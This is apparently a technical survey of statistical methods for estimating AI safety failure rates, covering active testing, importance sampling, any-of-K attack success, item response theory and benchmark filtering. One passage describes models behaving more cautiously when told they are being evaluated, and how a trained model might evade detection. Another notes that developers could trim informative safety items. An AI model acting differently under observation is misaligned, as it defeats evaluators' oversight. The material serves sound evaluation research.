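Active testing applies this idea one item at a time. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, wanted to estimate a model's average error when only a few correct answers were affordable. A second model, the surrogate, predicts the tested model's error on every item in a pool. The software then draws the next item at random, giving items with a larger predicted error a higher chance. A simple average over the drawn items would overstate the error, because hard items are over-represented. Kossen and colleagues remove this bias by multiplying each result by a weight:

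v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

N is the size of the pool, M is the number of items the tester can run, m is the current step, and q is the probability that the software would choose this item at this step. If all the remaining items had the same chance, the weight v is 1. If the tester can run 100 items from a pool of 10,000, an item drawn at the first step with five times the average chance gets a weight of 0.21, and one drawn with a fifth of the average chance gets 4.96.

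Like active testing, adaptive testing in item response theory chooses items one at a time, but it normally picks the item with the most Fisher information. Every other item then has no chance of selection at that step, so weights based on selection probability can't correct the estimate. Active testing avoids this problem by drawing items at random, with some chance of selection for every remaining item.

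Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, tried the method on Llama 2 and Gemma 3 with text-classification tasks such as detecting hate speech. It typically cut the estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random selection, even when the surrogate was much smaller than the tested model. It did badly on one dataset, which had many incorrect labels. Red-team judges also make mistakes, so testers should expect the same problem. Berrada and colleagues also provide an error estimate from a single run, but their nominal 95% intervals contained the true error only 88% of the time. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) uses easily obtained predictions to reduce the variance further, and gives confidence intervals that are valid for large samples. A safety tester could get these predictions from an automated judge and the labels from human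 reviewers.

These weights come from a general technique called importance sampling. The tester samples from a distribution in which failures are common, then weights each result by how much more or less likely it would have been under the real distribution. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) applied this to a model's inputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a model's responses. It sampled responses from a less safe version of the model and weighted each one by its probability under the tested model divided by its probability under the less safe version. A harmful response with probability 0.0001 under the tested model and 0.01 under the less safe version would count as one-hundredth of a failure.

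With this method, Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models. It also requires the less safe version to be capable of every response the tested model might give. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), if the less safe version rarely produces some kind of failure that the tested model does produce, a few enormous importance weights can ruin the estimate. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample only from the tested model and shift the sampling budget towards unfinished responses that look likely to end in the rare event.

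The failure probability for one prompt is a poor guide to the failure probability for the next. Angell and colleagues made 25 neutral rewordings of each harmful request and found that the probability of a harmful response could change by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A tester therefore needs a good sample of prompts as well as a good estimate for each. The researchers could use 30% of these prompts to predict the worst failure probabilities among the other 70%, but both groups came from the same set of rewordings, and real users might word their requests differently.

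### Selection that weights cannot undo

Weighting cannot correct for items that had no chance of selection. If the tester with 10,000 logged prompts had sampled only the flagged ones, the weighted estimate would have been 1.2% instead of 2.2%, and the tester could not have told from the results that failures were missing.

Even a model with a perfect score could have nearly any failure rate in deployment. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from the research lab of the security company APIsec, that failures could be concentrated in situations that are common in use and almost absent from the test. Kaur also measured the similarity of prompts in two popular sets of harmful requests and found that they resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled real user queries. This is unsurprising for sets that imitate attackers,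 and it doesn't show how closely they resemble real attacks.

A tester who knows how common the excluded situations are can at least put limits on the error. If those situations make up 1% of use and the model fails 0.1% of the time in the other 99%, its overall failure rate must be between about 0.1% and 1.1%. That range may be acceptable for rude replies, but useless for a hazard in which one failure could kill many people.

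Category weights also fail when testers choose items within a category because models failed them. Suppose 1,000 prompts fairly represent conversations about self-harm, and a model fails 20 of them, or 2%. A tester who wants a challenging suite keeps those 20 and adds 20 that the model passed, so the model now fails 50% of the self-harm items. Weighting by the prevalence of self-harm conversations still gives an estimate of self-harm failures that is 25 times too high, because the weight corrects the category's share of the total but not the inflated failure rate within it.

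This suite can still be used to estimate risk if there are good records of how its prompts were selected. The 20 failed prompts were certain to be included, and each of the 980 others had a chance of 20 in 980. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which weights each result by the inverse of its prompt's chance of inclusion, therefore recovers the 2%. The same weights work for a new model. But red teamers often rewrite a prompt until it works and save only the final version. They then have no list of candidates and no inclusion probabilities, so nobody can calculate the weights afterwards. The saved prompt shows that the failure can happen, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) observes that such an existence proof is not an estimate of the failure's probability.

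Choosing items on which one model failed also makes that model look worse than others. Suppose two models each fail 20 of the same 1,000 prompts, but only 5 of those prompts are failed by both. Their overall failure rates are equal, but on the 20 prompts the first model failed, its rate is 100% and the second model's is 25%. Part of such a gap may be luck, since a model can respond differently each time. If every prompt had the same 2% chance of failure, the 20 that failed in the first run would produce, on average, fewer than one failure in a second run. Testers can remove the effect of luck by collecting fresh responses after choosing the items, but this doesn't correct for choosing prompts that really are harder than average.

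### Counting a success if any attempt works

Testers can also select among attempts at the same item. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the tester counts a success when any of K independent attempts works, the success rate is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p = 0.01 for each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and, as in the jailbreak comparison described earlier, 98% for 392, even though the model is equally safe in all three cases.

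Two suites with the same average success rate can give very different results when each prompt is tried K times. Suppose a suite has ten prompts and an average success rate of 10% for a single attempt. If one prompt always works and the others never do, 50 attempts at each will still succeed on only 10% of the prompts. If every prompt works 10% of the time, 50 attempts at each will succeed at least once on about 99% of them. Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in Llama 2 when they varied the randomness of its responses. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the chance that at least one of 49 responses succeeded rose steadily with randomness. An earlier study had attributed the increase to the settings making the model more vulnerable, but much of it came from counting the best of many attempts.

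The any-of-K rate is the right estimand for a persistent attacker who can retry easily, can recognise a success and needs only one, such as someone seeking instructions for a weapon. K should reflect how many attempts the deployment allows, given factors such as the price of each attempt and how soon the provider would suspend the account. For ordinary users who each ask once, the single-attempt rate is the right one. If 392 people ask a medical question and each answer has a 1% chance of being dangerous, about four of them will get dangerous advice. There is also a 98% chance that at least one of them will, but that figure is much less useful to a hospital.

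The two estimands can rank models differently. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to several small models without a jailbreak. When only the most likely response was counted, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With repeated sampling, Llama at first did better than Qwen, but it did worse after about 1,000 responses per request. After 10,000, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

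Readers can't always convert a published failure rate per prompt into a failure rate per response. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts after sampling five responses to each. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt as a failure, the failure rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

Testers who want the any-of-K rate should also not put an estimated p straight into the formula, because the result is biased. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) instead uses more than K attempts and calculates the share of all possible groups of K that contain a success. If one of ten attempts succeeds, half of the possible groups of five include it, so the estimate for K = 5 is 50%. Putting p = 0.1 into the formula would give 41%.

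Selection among attacks raises the same problem as selection among attempts. Suppose three attacks each work on a different third of the goals. An attacker who tries all three succeeds on every goal, while an attacker who must use the same one every time succeeds on a third. Papers have reported both kinds of figure as attack success rates.

### How many items rare failures require

Even a perfectly representative suite may be too small. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent items is (1 − p)ⁿ. To make that chance less than 5%, according to Kaur, a tester needs:

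| True failure rate | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

If a model fails at rate p, a tester needs about 3/p items to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. It follows that if a model fails none of n items, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the "rule of three". Passing all 520 prompts, the size of one popular suite, therefore supports a claim that the rate is below 0.6%. That result shifts the odds toward a rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1% by a factor of about 14, but toward 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3.

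Comparing two models takes more prompts than checking one. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting that one fails 1% of the time and the other 0.5%. Suites that contain many variations of the same prompt need even more, because similar prompts tend to fail together. If prompts come in families of ten and the correlation within a family is 0.1, the variance of the estimated failure rate is 1.9 times as large, so 520 prompts give an estimate about as precise as 274 independent ones would.

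Judges also become less useful as failures become rarer. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of safe responses. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the judge will flag about 1.1% of responses, and more than nine in ten of those will be safe. A tester looking for rare failures should have people check every flagged response, and enough of the others to find out what the judge misses.

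For the most severe failures, the amount of testing needed quickly becomes impractical. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that showing a difference in severe outcomes between automated driving systems requires hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

Selecting items by category can greatly reduce the number needed when a situation is rare but failure within it is common. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 involves a user who hints at suicide, and that the model handles 20% of these badly. A random sample would need about 150,000 conversations for a 95% chance of containing even one such failure. A tester who collects 100 representative conversations of this kind can estimate the 20% to within about eight points, then multiply by the prevalence to estimate how often such failures occur overall. This doesn't work for failures scattered thinly across ordinary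 requests, because the tester has no category to collect from. The tester then needs either a very large random sample or good enough predictions of where the model will fail to make active testing or importance sampling worthwhile.

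## What item-level data from safety benchmarks show

Most safety scores are published without the models' responses to individual items, so readers can't tell which items separated the models. The responses that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected from 192 models on eight benchmarks show which items did. Dropping unanswered items and items on which all the models agreed reduced the set from 5,255 items to 5,067, and may have hidden some failures that every model shares.

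### More than one kind of safety

A single ability, θ, makes sense only if models that do well on one kind of safety item also do well on the others. To check this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each benchmark, then used factor analysis to find a few underlying tendencies that explain why some abilities rise and fall together. Across the 134 models with complete scores, one tendency explained 47% of the variation, two together explained 69%, and three together explained 77%.

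They named the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness is the clearest. Abilities on HarmBench and on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, correlate at 0.89, so a tester who has run one learns little more about how models rank by running the other. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful, and a model passes by answering them. Ability on it correlates negatively with ability on the other two, at between −0.67 and −0.77, because models that refuse more of the harmful requests also tend to refuse more of the harmless ones.

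In an average of these three benchmarks, the opposing scores partly cancel out. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 25 adaptively chosen items to reproduce the models' order on this average, with a correlation of 0.79. When they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores, so that all three benchmarks rewarded refusal, the correlation rose to 0.96. But the reversed average gives its top score to a model that refuses everything. A hospital may want a chatbot that won't supply poison recipes but will explain what to do after an overdose. It needs separate scores for refusing harmful requests and answering safe ones, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also recommend, even if a few items can reproduce the models' order on the combined score.

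The number of tendencies is less certain. When the researchers fitted the individual items directly, two tendencies scored best on one standard criterion, but the researchers consider it well established only that there are at least two. The groups also match how the benchmarks are scored. Language models judge the responses in all four benchmarks in the refusal group, while the two benchmarks that define contextual harm are the only ones scored by searching responses for set phrases. Some of the apparent difference between kinds of safety may therefore come from the scoring methods.

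Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, sent 315 harmful prompts in ten languages to 61 configurations of 16 models, ten times each, and concluded that safety is mostly a single dimension. The first dimension accounted for 7.37 times as much variation as the second. On another multilingual benchmark the ratio was 3.31, just above the conventional threshold of 3. Their conclusion is compatible with the seemingly opposite one above, because these prompts all test whether a model refuses harmful requests. A model that refuses to help with theft will usually refuse to help with weapons too, but its refusals are weak evidence of how truthful it is or how it treats harmless questions.

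Items within one benchmark can measure different things. *BenchMIRT* (2026), a method from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), estimates how well each item separates models on several abilities at once. Ai2 fitted it to 100 models' responses to more than 34,000 questions from ten safety benchmarks and six reasoning benchmarks, without labelling which benchmarks were which. Two abilities emerged, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning. HarmBench's requests for phishing emails mostly tracked safety, but its requests for copyrighted song lyrics tracked it much less. In WildJailbreak, the harmful prompts tracked safety, while the 250 harmless ones tracked reasoning more than safety.

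BBQ, a test of social stereotyping, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and hardly at all with safety. One of its questions is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model can fail it by confusing the two. Knowing that poor reasoning caused the failure helps a developer decide what to fix, but it is a poor reason to drop the item from a risk estimate, because the person being stereotyped is harmed just as much. WMDP, which tests for dangerous knowledge and counts ignorance as safe, correlated at −0.89 with reasoning. Less capable models looked safer because they knew less, and they probably were safer with respect to this hazard.

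### Short tests compared with random samples

The items with the most Fisher information should rank models most efficiently. Spagliardi and colleagues tested this by setting aside ten models, fitting the item parameters to the rest, and comparing the ten models' order on a short test with their order on the full benchmark. They repeated this with 70 to 100 random splits of the models. They measured how well the two orders agreed using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical. The table gives the shortest adaptive test that reached 0.90, or the longest one they tried if none did, and the correlation for the same number of random items.

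| Benchmark | Items in full | Items in short test | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

On AIR-Bench, six adaptively selected items could replace a far larger test. On HarmBench, adaptive selection had no advantage over random selection. On SafetyBench, adaptive selection reached about 0.71 with 19 items, compared with 0.46 for random selection. But random selection passed 0.90 with about 556 items, and adaptive selection never reached that level.

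Even with a correlation of 0.91, a short test can make ranking mistakes that matter to a buyer. If it swaps the first and second of ten models, the third and fourth, and so on, the correlation is still 0.94. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) compared pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test. When two models were 2 points apart on the full test, no method of choosing ten questions put them in the right order more than 65% of the time. It often took about 250 questions to rank closely matched models consistently, and at that length random sampling was competitive with the more elaborate methods.

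Safety benchmarks show the same pattern at smaller sizes. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to estimate each model's full-benchmark score as well as its rank. With ten items, adaptive testing had 18% to 34% less error than random selection on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. With 25 items, it had 4% to 21% less. By 50 items, random selection matched or beat adaptive testing on five of the eight benchmarks. The advantage of adaptive testing lasted longer on a composite of all eight, where random selection needed about 55 items to match 25 adaptive ones.

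They also built a fixed 25-item test for each of the three tendencies. Compared with random sets of the same size, these tests cut the error by about 24% for refusal strictness, 15% for truthfulness and only 3% for contextual harm.

Spagliardi and colleagues attribute adaptive testing's shrinking advantage on AIR-Bench to the small number of highly discriminating items. Adaptive testing soon uses them up, while a larger random sample includes some of them by chance. Random sampling has another advantage when the goal is to estimate a score, because the sample's pass rate directly estimates the full benchmark's. Informative items are mostly borderline ones, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had to fit a curve to convert short-test results into full scores. This conversion relies on new models following the same curve as the old ones.

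*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), compared 11 ways of predicting full scores on 19 benchmarks. A random sample with a fitted regression beat most of the alternatives, and accuracy fell markedly for models stronger than those used in the fitting. Both safety studies divided their models at random, so the models they set aside came from the same generations as the ones they fitted. Their predictions may be less accurate for a new frontier model.

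Random samples can also go wrong, and they often go wrong for every model at once. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, studied 70 general text, image and agent benchmarks. A random tenth of a text benchmark gave scores that were off by 3.2 points on average, about the same as a leading method based on item response theory, but a few unlucky samples were much worse. Language models tend to fail the same items, so a sample with too many easy items flatters them all. The typical size of this shared error is:

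s = σ√[(N − k)/(k(N − 1))] × √[ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]

N is the number of items in the benchmark, k the number in the sample, and M the number of models. σ is the standard deviation of a model's item scores, and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between two models' results. If 100 models each fail 10% of 1,000 items and ρ is 0.4, a sample of 50 items has a shared error of about 2.6 points. Testing more models doesn't reduce this error much, because the term in ρ doesn't shrink as M grows.

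A shared error barely affects a ranking, but it makes every model's estimated failure rate too high or too low, so it matters mainly when estimating risk. Ling and colleagues reduce it by drawing many random samples of items, running a few cheap models on a larger pool, and keeping the sample on which those models' scores are closest to their scores on the pool. This halved the chance of a large error compared with competing methods.

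Plain random sampling therefore loses little accuracy when a tester can run 50 or more items from each benchmark. Unlike ordinary adaptive testing, it also gives each item a known probability of inclusion, which testers need to reweight the results later.

### Why item parameters are unstable

Discrimination estimates are particularly fragile. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models tested on AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, into two halves and compared the estimates from each. The top items kept only 28% of their discrimination without priors and 68% with them, both lower than on HarmBench. The researchers recommend using such priors routinely, because studies of language models will include few models for some time.

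SafetyBench illustrates the problem of estimating item properties from too few models. Spagliardi and colleagues set aside ten of their 29 models and used the other 19 to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of 11,435 items. The rank correlation was 0.97 when the software used those estimates to score more than 3,000 random items, but it reached only 0.82 when the software also chose the items. The estimates were evidently good enough for scoring, so the problem was in the selection. Adaptive testing selects items with extreme discrimination estimates, and with only 19 models, many of those extremes were probably due to chance.

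Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested methods for fitting item response models on simulated data, where the true abilities and item parameters were known. Across 18,000 conditions, the classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Both situations are common in safety testing, where the models tested often include many similar ones from a few developers.

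The responses are also noisy. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sent the same items to some of the models a second time. For a typical model, the verdict changed on 2.8% of items in one benchmark and on 25% in TruthfulQA, where a small change in wording can push a response across the scoring threshold. Zhang and colleagues simulated responses that depended on a single ability. The main dimension recovered 24% of the variation with one response per item and 73% with ten.

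Noise of this kind mostly averages out when ability is estimated from several hundred items, so the negative correlation between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones is credible. It affects single items much more, so the estimated discrimination of one phishing prompt is much less credible.

### Differences between models near the ceiling

On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, a set of adversarial dialogues written by people, 67 of 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of items. Spagliardi and colleagues report that the estimated abilities of those 67 models still ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, so two models with scores of 95.7% and 99.9% could differ by nearly five units of ability. They present the estimates as a way to distinguish models whose scores are all close to the maximum.

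The difference between those two models is real and could matter a great deal. One failed 43 of the 1,000 items and the other failed one. The simple 95% confidence interval for the first model's failure rate is about 3.1% to 5.7%, while the second's is entirely below 0.6%. At the measured rates, a million prompts like these would produce 43,000 failures from the first model and 1,000 from the second. Readers could easily miss the size of this difference on a chart that shows scores of 96% and 100%.

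The failure rates, 4.3% and 0.1%, already show the gap between the two models without a fitted statistical model. The ability scale makes the gap look larger because it stretches differences near the ends, much as log-odds do. The log-odds of a score p, ln(p/(1 − p)), are 3.1 for the first model and 6.9 for the second. Ranking models by ability instead of raw score hardly changes their order, since the two measures agreed at 0.97 or better on every benchmark.

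The stretching also magnifies the effect of chance. If the safer model had failed three items instead of one, its log-odds would have dropped by 1.1, whereas two more failures would have lowered the other model's by only 0.05. Given how often a model's verdict changes on a second run, differences in ability among the best models may depend on only two or three responses. To separate those models, a tester needs more responses on the items that some of them fail, while a buyer who wants to know what the gap means for customers needs to know how closely customers' messages resemble the test dialogues.

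### From the full benchmark to deployment

Reproducing a benchmark's results, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn, doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment. Even a close match between the short test and the full benchmark guarantees surprisingly little about failures in use. If a short test has a correlation of r₁ with the full benchmark, and the benchmark has a correlation of r₂ with failures in use, the short test's own correlation with failures in use must lie within:

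r₁r₂ ± √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

With r₁ = 0.91 and a hypothetical r₂ of 0.5, the short test's correlation with deployment could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.81. The short test might hardly predict deployment at all, or it might predict it better than the full benchmark does.

Models with equal ability can also fail in different situations. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analyzed all 8,911 pairs of their models and found 41 so close that a 40-item test couldn't separate them on any benchmark. The two models in such a pair still gave different verdicts on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total. Some of this disagreement is the noise that appears when one model answers the same item twice. Any remaining disagreement could mean that the two models carry quite different risks in use, depending on which of those situations users bring to them more often.

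Another obstacle is that a model may behave more safely in tests than in use. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated this by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They applied the statistic that flags unlikely combinations of passes and failures, set to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. It flagged 90% of runs in which a model was cautious only in its weakest category, but only 35% of runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because those results look like those of an ordinary safer model. When they also compared each model's ability with an earlier estimate, they detected at least 94% of both kinds of run. A model trained to hide the change might be harder to detect than one following a prompt.

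This check used 196 HarmBench items, and a repeat with 100 gave almost the same results for the simplest prompt. A ten-item test would give an auditor much less data, so anyone worried about such behaviour has a reason to run more items than they would need to rank models.

### Six items and 314 risk categories

AIR-Bench sorts its 5,694 items into 314 risk categories, so a six-item test leaves at least 308 categories untested. The short test still reproduces the full benchmark's ranking of models fairly well because a model that refuses requests in one category tends to refuse them in others. The six items measure that general tendency, and the tester uses it to infer how a model would respond in the untested categories.

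The inference fails when a safeguard breaks in only one category. AIR-Bench has about 18 items per category, so if a model began to fail all 18 in one category, its overall score would drop by only 0.3 points. The failure would be obvious in the category results. A six-item test has no category results, and if each category were equally likely to appear, the test would include the affected one only about 2% of the time.

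Spagliardi and colleagues also used only English items, but Zhang and colleagues found that the language in which a model fails most often varies by model. Of their 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English. These included all 16 from the Grok family, which failed 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models were often weakest in Swahili or Javanese. AIR-Bench also grades how serious a violation is, but Spagliardi and colleagues treated all grades below the safest as equal failures, as the two-parameter model requires.

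Spagliardi and colleagues reasonably reply to the objection about coverage that a tester who runs fewer redundant items can run more of other benchmarks. A safety evaluation usually needs several. On AIR-Bench, using six items instead of 5,694 frees 5,688 responses per model. Testing three items from every category would use only 942 responses, a sixth of the full benchmark. If a safeguard failed on half the prompts in some category, three items from it would include at least one failure 87.5% of the time. The tester could use the remaining responses to test other languages, longer conversations or repeated attempts.

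The reply depends on the tester spending the savings this way and on the savings being large. Spagliardi and colleagues paid about $100 to run 29 models through SafetyBench and the WMDP biology questions, or roughly $3.50 per model for 12,708 items. Saving 99% of that would not pay for an hour of an expert red teamer's time. The savings are substantial when people must judge the responses or when each item is a long task for an AI agent. A developer could then use a short test to follow a model through training and keep the broad one for release.

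Item-level data can also help someone weaken a test. Ai2 warns that a developer could use estimates of which safety questions are most informative to remove those questions, leaving a test that an unsafe model could pass. Ai2 published the method anyway, partly because existing tools already make such trimming possible. An outside reader can detect the trimming only if the developer publishes the full list of candidate items and the rule used to choose among them.

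## How the rule for choosing items changes scores and rankings

When testers publish their rule for choosing items, outsiders can work out how a different rule would have changed the results. This question came up in language-understanding research in 2021, when models had begun to outscore people on the standard tests. One popular remedy was adversarial filtering, in which testers use an existing model, the reference model, to find and discard easy items. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) examined how much the results depend on the choice of reference model.

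### Filtering with a reference model

Phang and colleagues used 18 models and four tests. Two of the tests, MNLI and SNLI, require a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two contain multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. Each model served in turn as the reference model, and the researchers then tested all 18 on the items left after filtering.

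The filter, called AFLite, represents each item as a list of numbers taken from the reference model. It trains many simple classifiers on these numbers, each with a different random part of the training data, and removes any test item that most of them get right. It repeats this until few items qualify for removal. In most cases, the first round removed more than half of the test.

Filtering with a strong reference model made the tests harder for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test. On the version filtered with the strongest model, they scored between 35% and 45%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

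The order of the models also changed, in a different way for each reference model. On the multiple-choice tests, stronger models still tended to rank higher. On MNLI and SNLI, the strongest reference models badly distorted the ranking. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered tests may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the filter may have left items so hard that the models mostly guess, so that chance decides much of the order. Chance could have a large effect, because eighteen models spread over ten points are on average about 0.6 points apart, and a score based on 1,000 items has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

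When the pretrained model used to filter the items was also tested on them, it usually lost several places in the ranking and never gained any, which chance does not explain. A similar pattern appeared in ANLI, a test with items written to fool particular models. The second and third rounds targeted RoBERTa-Large, which scored well below the level of random guessing on those items, while most other models scored about at that level.

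### Why related models lose ground

A reference model may fail an item because the item is hard for every model, because the model's family has a particular weakness, or by chance. A filter that selects the items the reference model fails includes all three kinds, but only the generally hard items are equally hard for unrelated models.

A suite built from one model's failures makes that model and related models look worse than others. Suppose reference model R and two equally safe models, S and T, each fail 100 of 1,000 safety items. S comes from R's developer and shares 60 of R's failures, while T comes from another developer and shares 30. If the suite contains only the 100 items that R failed, S fails 60 and T fails 30, so S looks twice as unsafe as T.

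Chance also causes regression to the mean, the tendency for an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. If R's responses vary from run to run, it might fail only 80 of those 100 items the second time. A developer who tests an updated model on its predecessor's failures could therefore see a 20-point improvement even if the update did nothing.

Filtering also collects faulty items. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI item, and Phang and colleagues found that the stronger the reference model, the less those people had agreed on the labels of the surviving items. Some items may be difficult or ambiguous, and others may have the wrong label. Safety suites run the same risk when an automated judge classifies responses as failures, because the filter keeps the judge's false alarms along with the real failures.

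### The penalty in newer models

The models in the 2021 study were small by current standards, but the penalty has reappeared in recent models. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tests whether models can spot grammatical errors in 30 languages. Linguists wrote sentences, tried them on a panel of five models (one each from Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek), and submitted those that at least two models misjudged. For each language, the final test consists mainly of the sentences that the most panel models misjudged.

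To measure the bias, Burkert and colleagues rescored every model on only the sentences that had qualified without a given family's panel model. Scores run from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement, and the best model scored only 0.36 on the full test. Meta's models gained 0.11 relative to the other models, DeepSeek's and xAI's each gained 0.07, Google's gained 0.02, and OpenAI's lost 0.01. The penalty was therefore negligible for Google and OpenAI. It also affected xAI's later models, Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3, even though the xAI model on the panel was Grok 4.1 Fast.

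A filter can also favour the models used to build it. In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a Japanese suite of medical safety conversations from 3,350 candidate requests. To confirm that the requests were harmful, they kept the 1,935 that at least two of five models refused. This could inflate the scores of later models from the same five families, since they probably refuse similar requests.

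Liu and colleagues checked for such an advantage. On a ten-point safety scale, 15 models from the filtering families scored about 1.1 points higher on average than three outside models. One statistical test found no significant difference (p = 0.30), but a bootstrap interval for the difference narrowly excluded zero (0.03 to 2.11). With only three outside models, neither result is conclusive, as Liu and colleagues largely accept. A more direct check would be to rescore each family on requests that two of the other four families had refused, much as Burkert and colleagues did.

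The same filter may have removed some of the most important items. It discarded 1,415 requests, or 42%, because at most one of the five models refused them. Many of these requests may have been harmless, but if any were harmful, at least four of the five models failed to refuse them. Someone would have to read the discarded requests to find out.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark of factual accuracy, avoids some of this bias by filtering questions with different models from the ones it ranks. For one of its tests, it kept only questions that five open-weight models all failed, and used those questions to evaluate proprietary models. This works as long as the two groups of models don't share training data or a developer. The filtering doesn't make the remaining questions typical of what users ask.

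### Selecting for a wide gap

Keeping only the items that a strong model fails tends to push scores together. Keeping the items on which models disagree pulls them apart. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Benchmarking*, used the second approach in VLSafetyBencher, software that builds safety suites for models that accept both images and text. It starts with about 300,000 images, generates questions to go with them, and selects 4,000 items using this score:

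C = 0.5 × separability + 0.3 × harmfulness + 0.2 × diversity

Separability is the entropy of the models' results:

separability = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of a group of models that respond harmfully. Entropy is 0 when all the models give the same result and 1 when they split evenly. Harmfulness is the average probability, according to three automated judges, that the models' responses are harmful:

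harmfulness = Σ pᵢⱼ / (J × M)

In this formula, pᵢⱼ is judge i's probability for model j's response, J is the number of judges and M the number of models. Diversity depends on the items already selected:

diversity = (ΔH + d) / 2

ΔH measures how much adding an item evens out the mix of hazard categories, and d is that item's distance from the most similar item in the suite. The software adds the highest-scoring item, recalculates the scores and repeats.

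The table shows the combined score for separability and harmfulness, assuming that the judges' average probability equals the share of models that fail.

| Models that fail the item | Separability | Score before diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.65 |
| 60% | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.30 |

An item that 60% of the models fail scores more than twice as high as one that they all fail. Like Fisher information, the rule favours items of medium difficulty. Unlike discrimination in item response theory, entropy doesn't depend on which models fail, so an item that only the safest half of the models fail gets the same separability score as one that only the least safe half fail.

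Zhu and colleagues evaluated 35 models on the resulting suite. The safest, Claude Sonnet 4, responded safely 97.8% of the time, and the least safe, InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B, did so 27.8% of the time. This gap of 69.97 points was 15.67 points wider than the gap on SafeBench, the human-built suite with the next widest. When the researchers removed the selection step, the gap shrank to 40.37 points and the same models' average attack success rate fell by almost half, from 39% to 21%.

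The gap between the best and worst models depends heavily on those two models. Without InstructBLIP, the least safe of the 20 models in the paper's main results, the gap would shrink to about 55 points, because the next least safe model failed 57.5% of the time. The average distance of the models' scores from their mean is better evidence that the suite separates models, because it uses every model's score. It was 15.0 points on the new suite and 8.3 on SafeBench.

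Zhu and colleagues may have evaluated the same models they used to select the items. They describe the models used for selection only as a "randomly selected" set and do not report excluding them from the 35 they evaluated. If the groups overlap, part of the separation between models may come from fitting the suite to those models, and the separation could be smaller for new ones.

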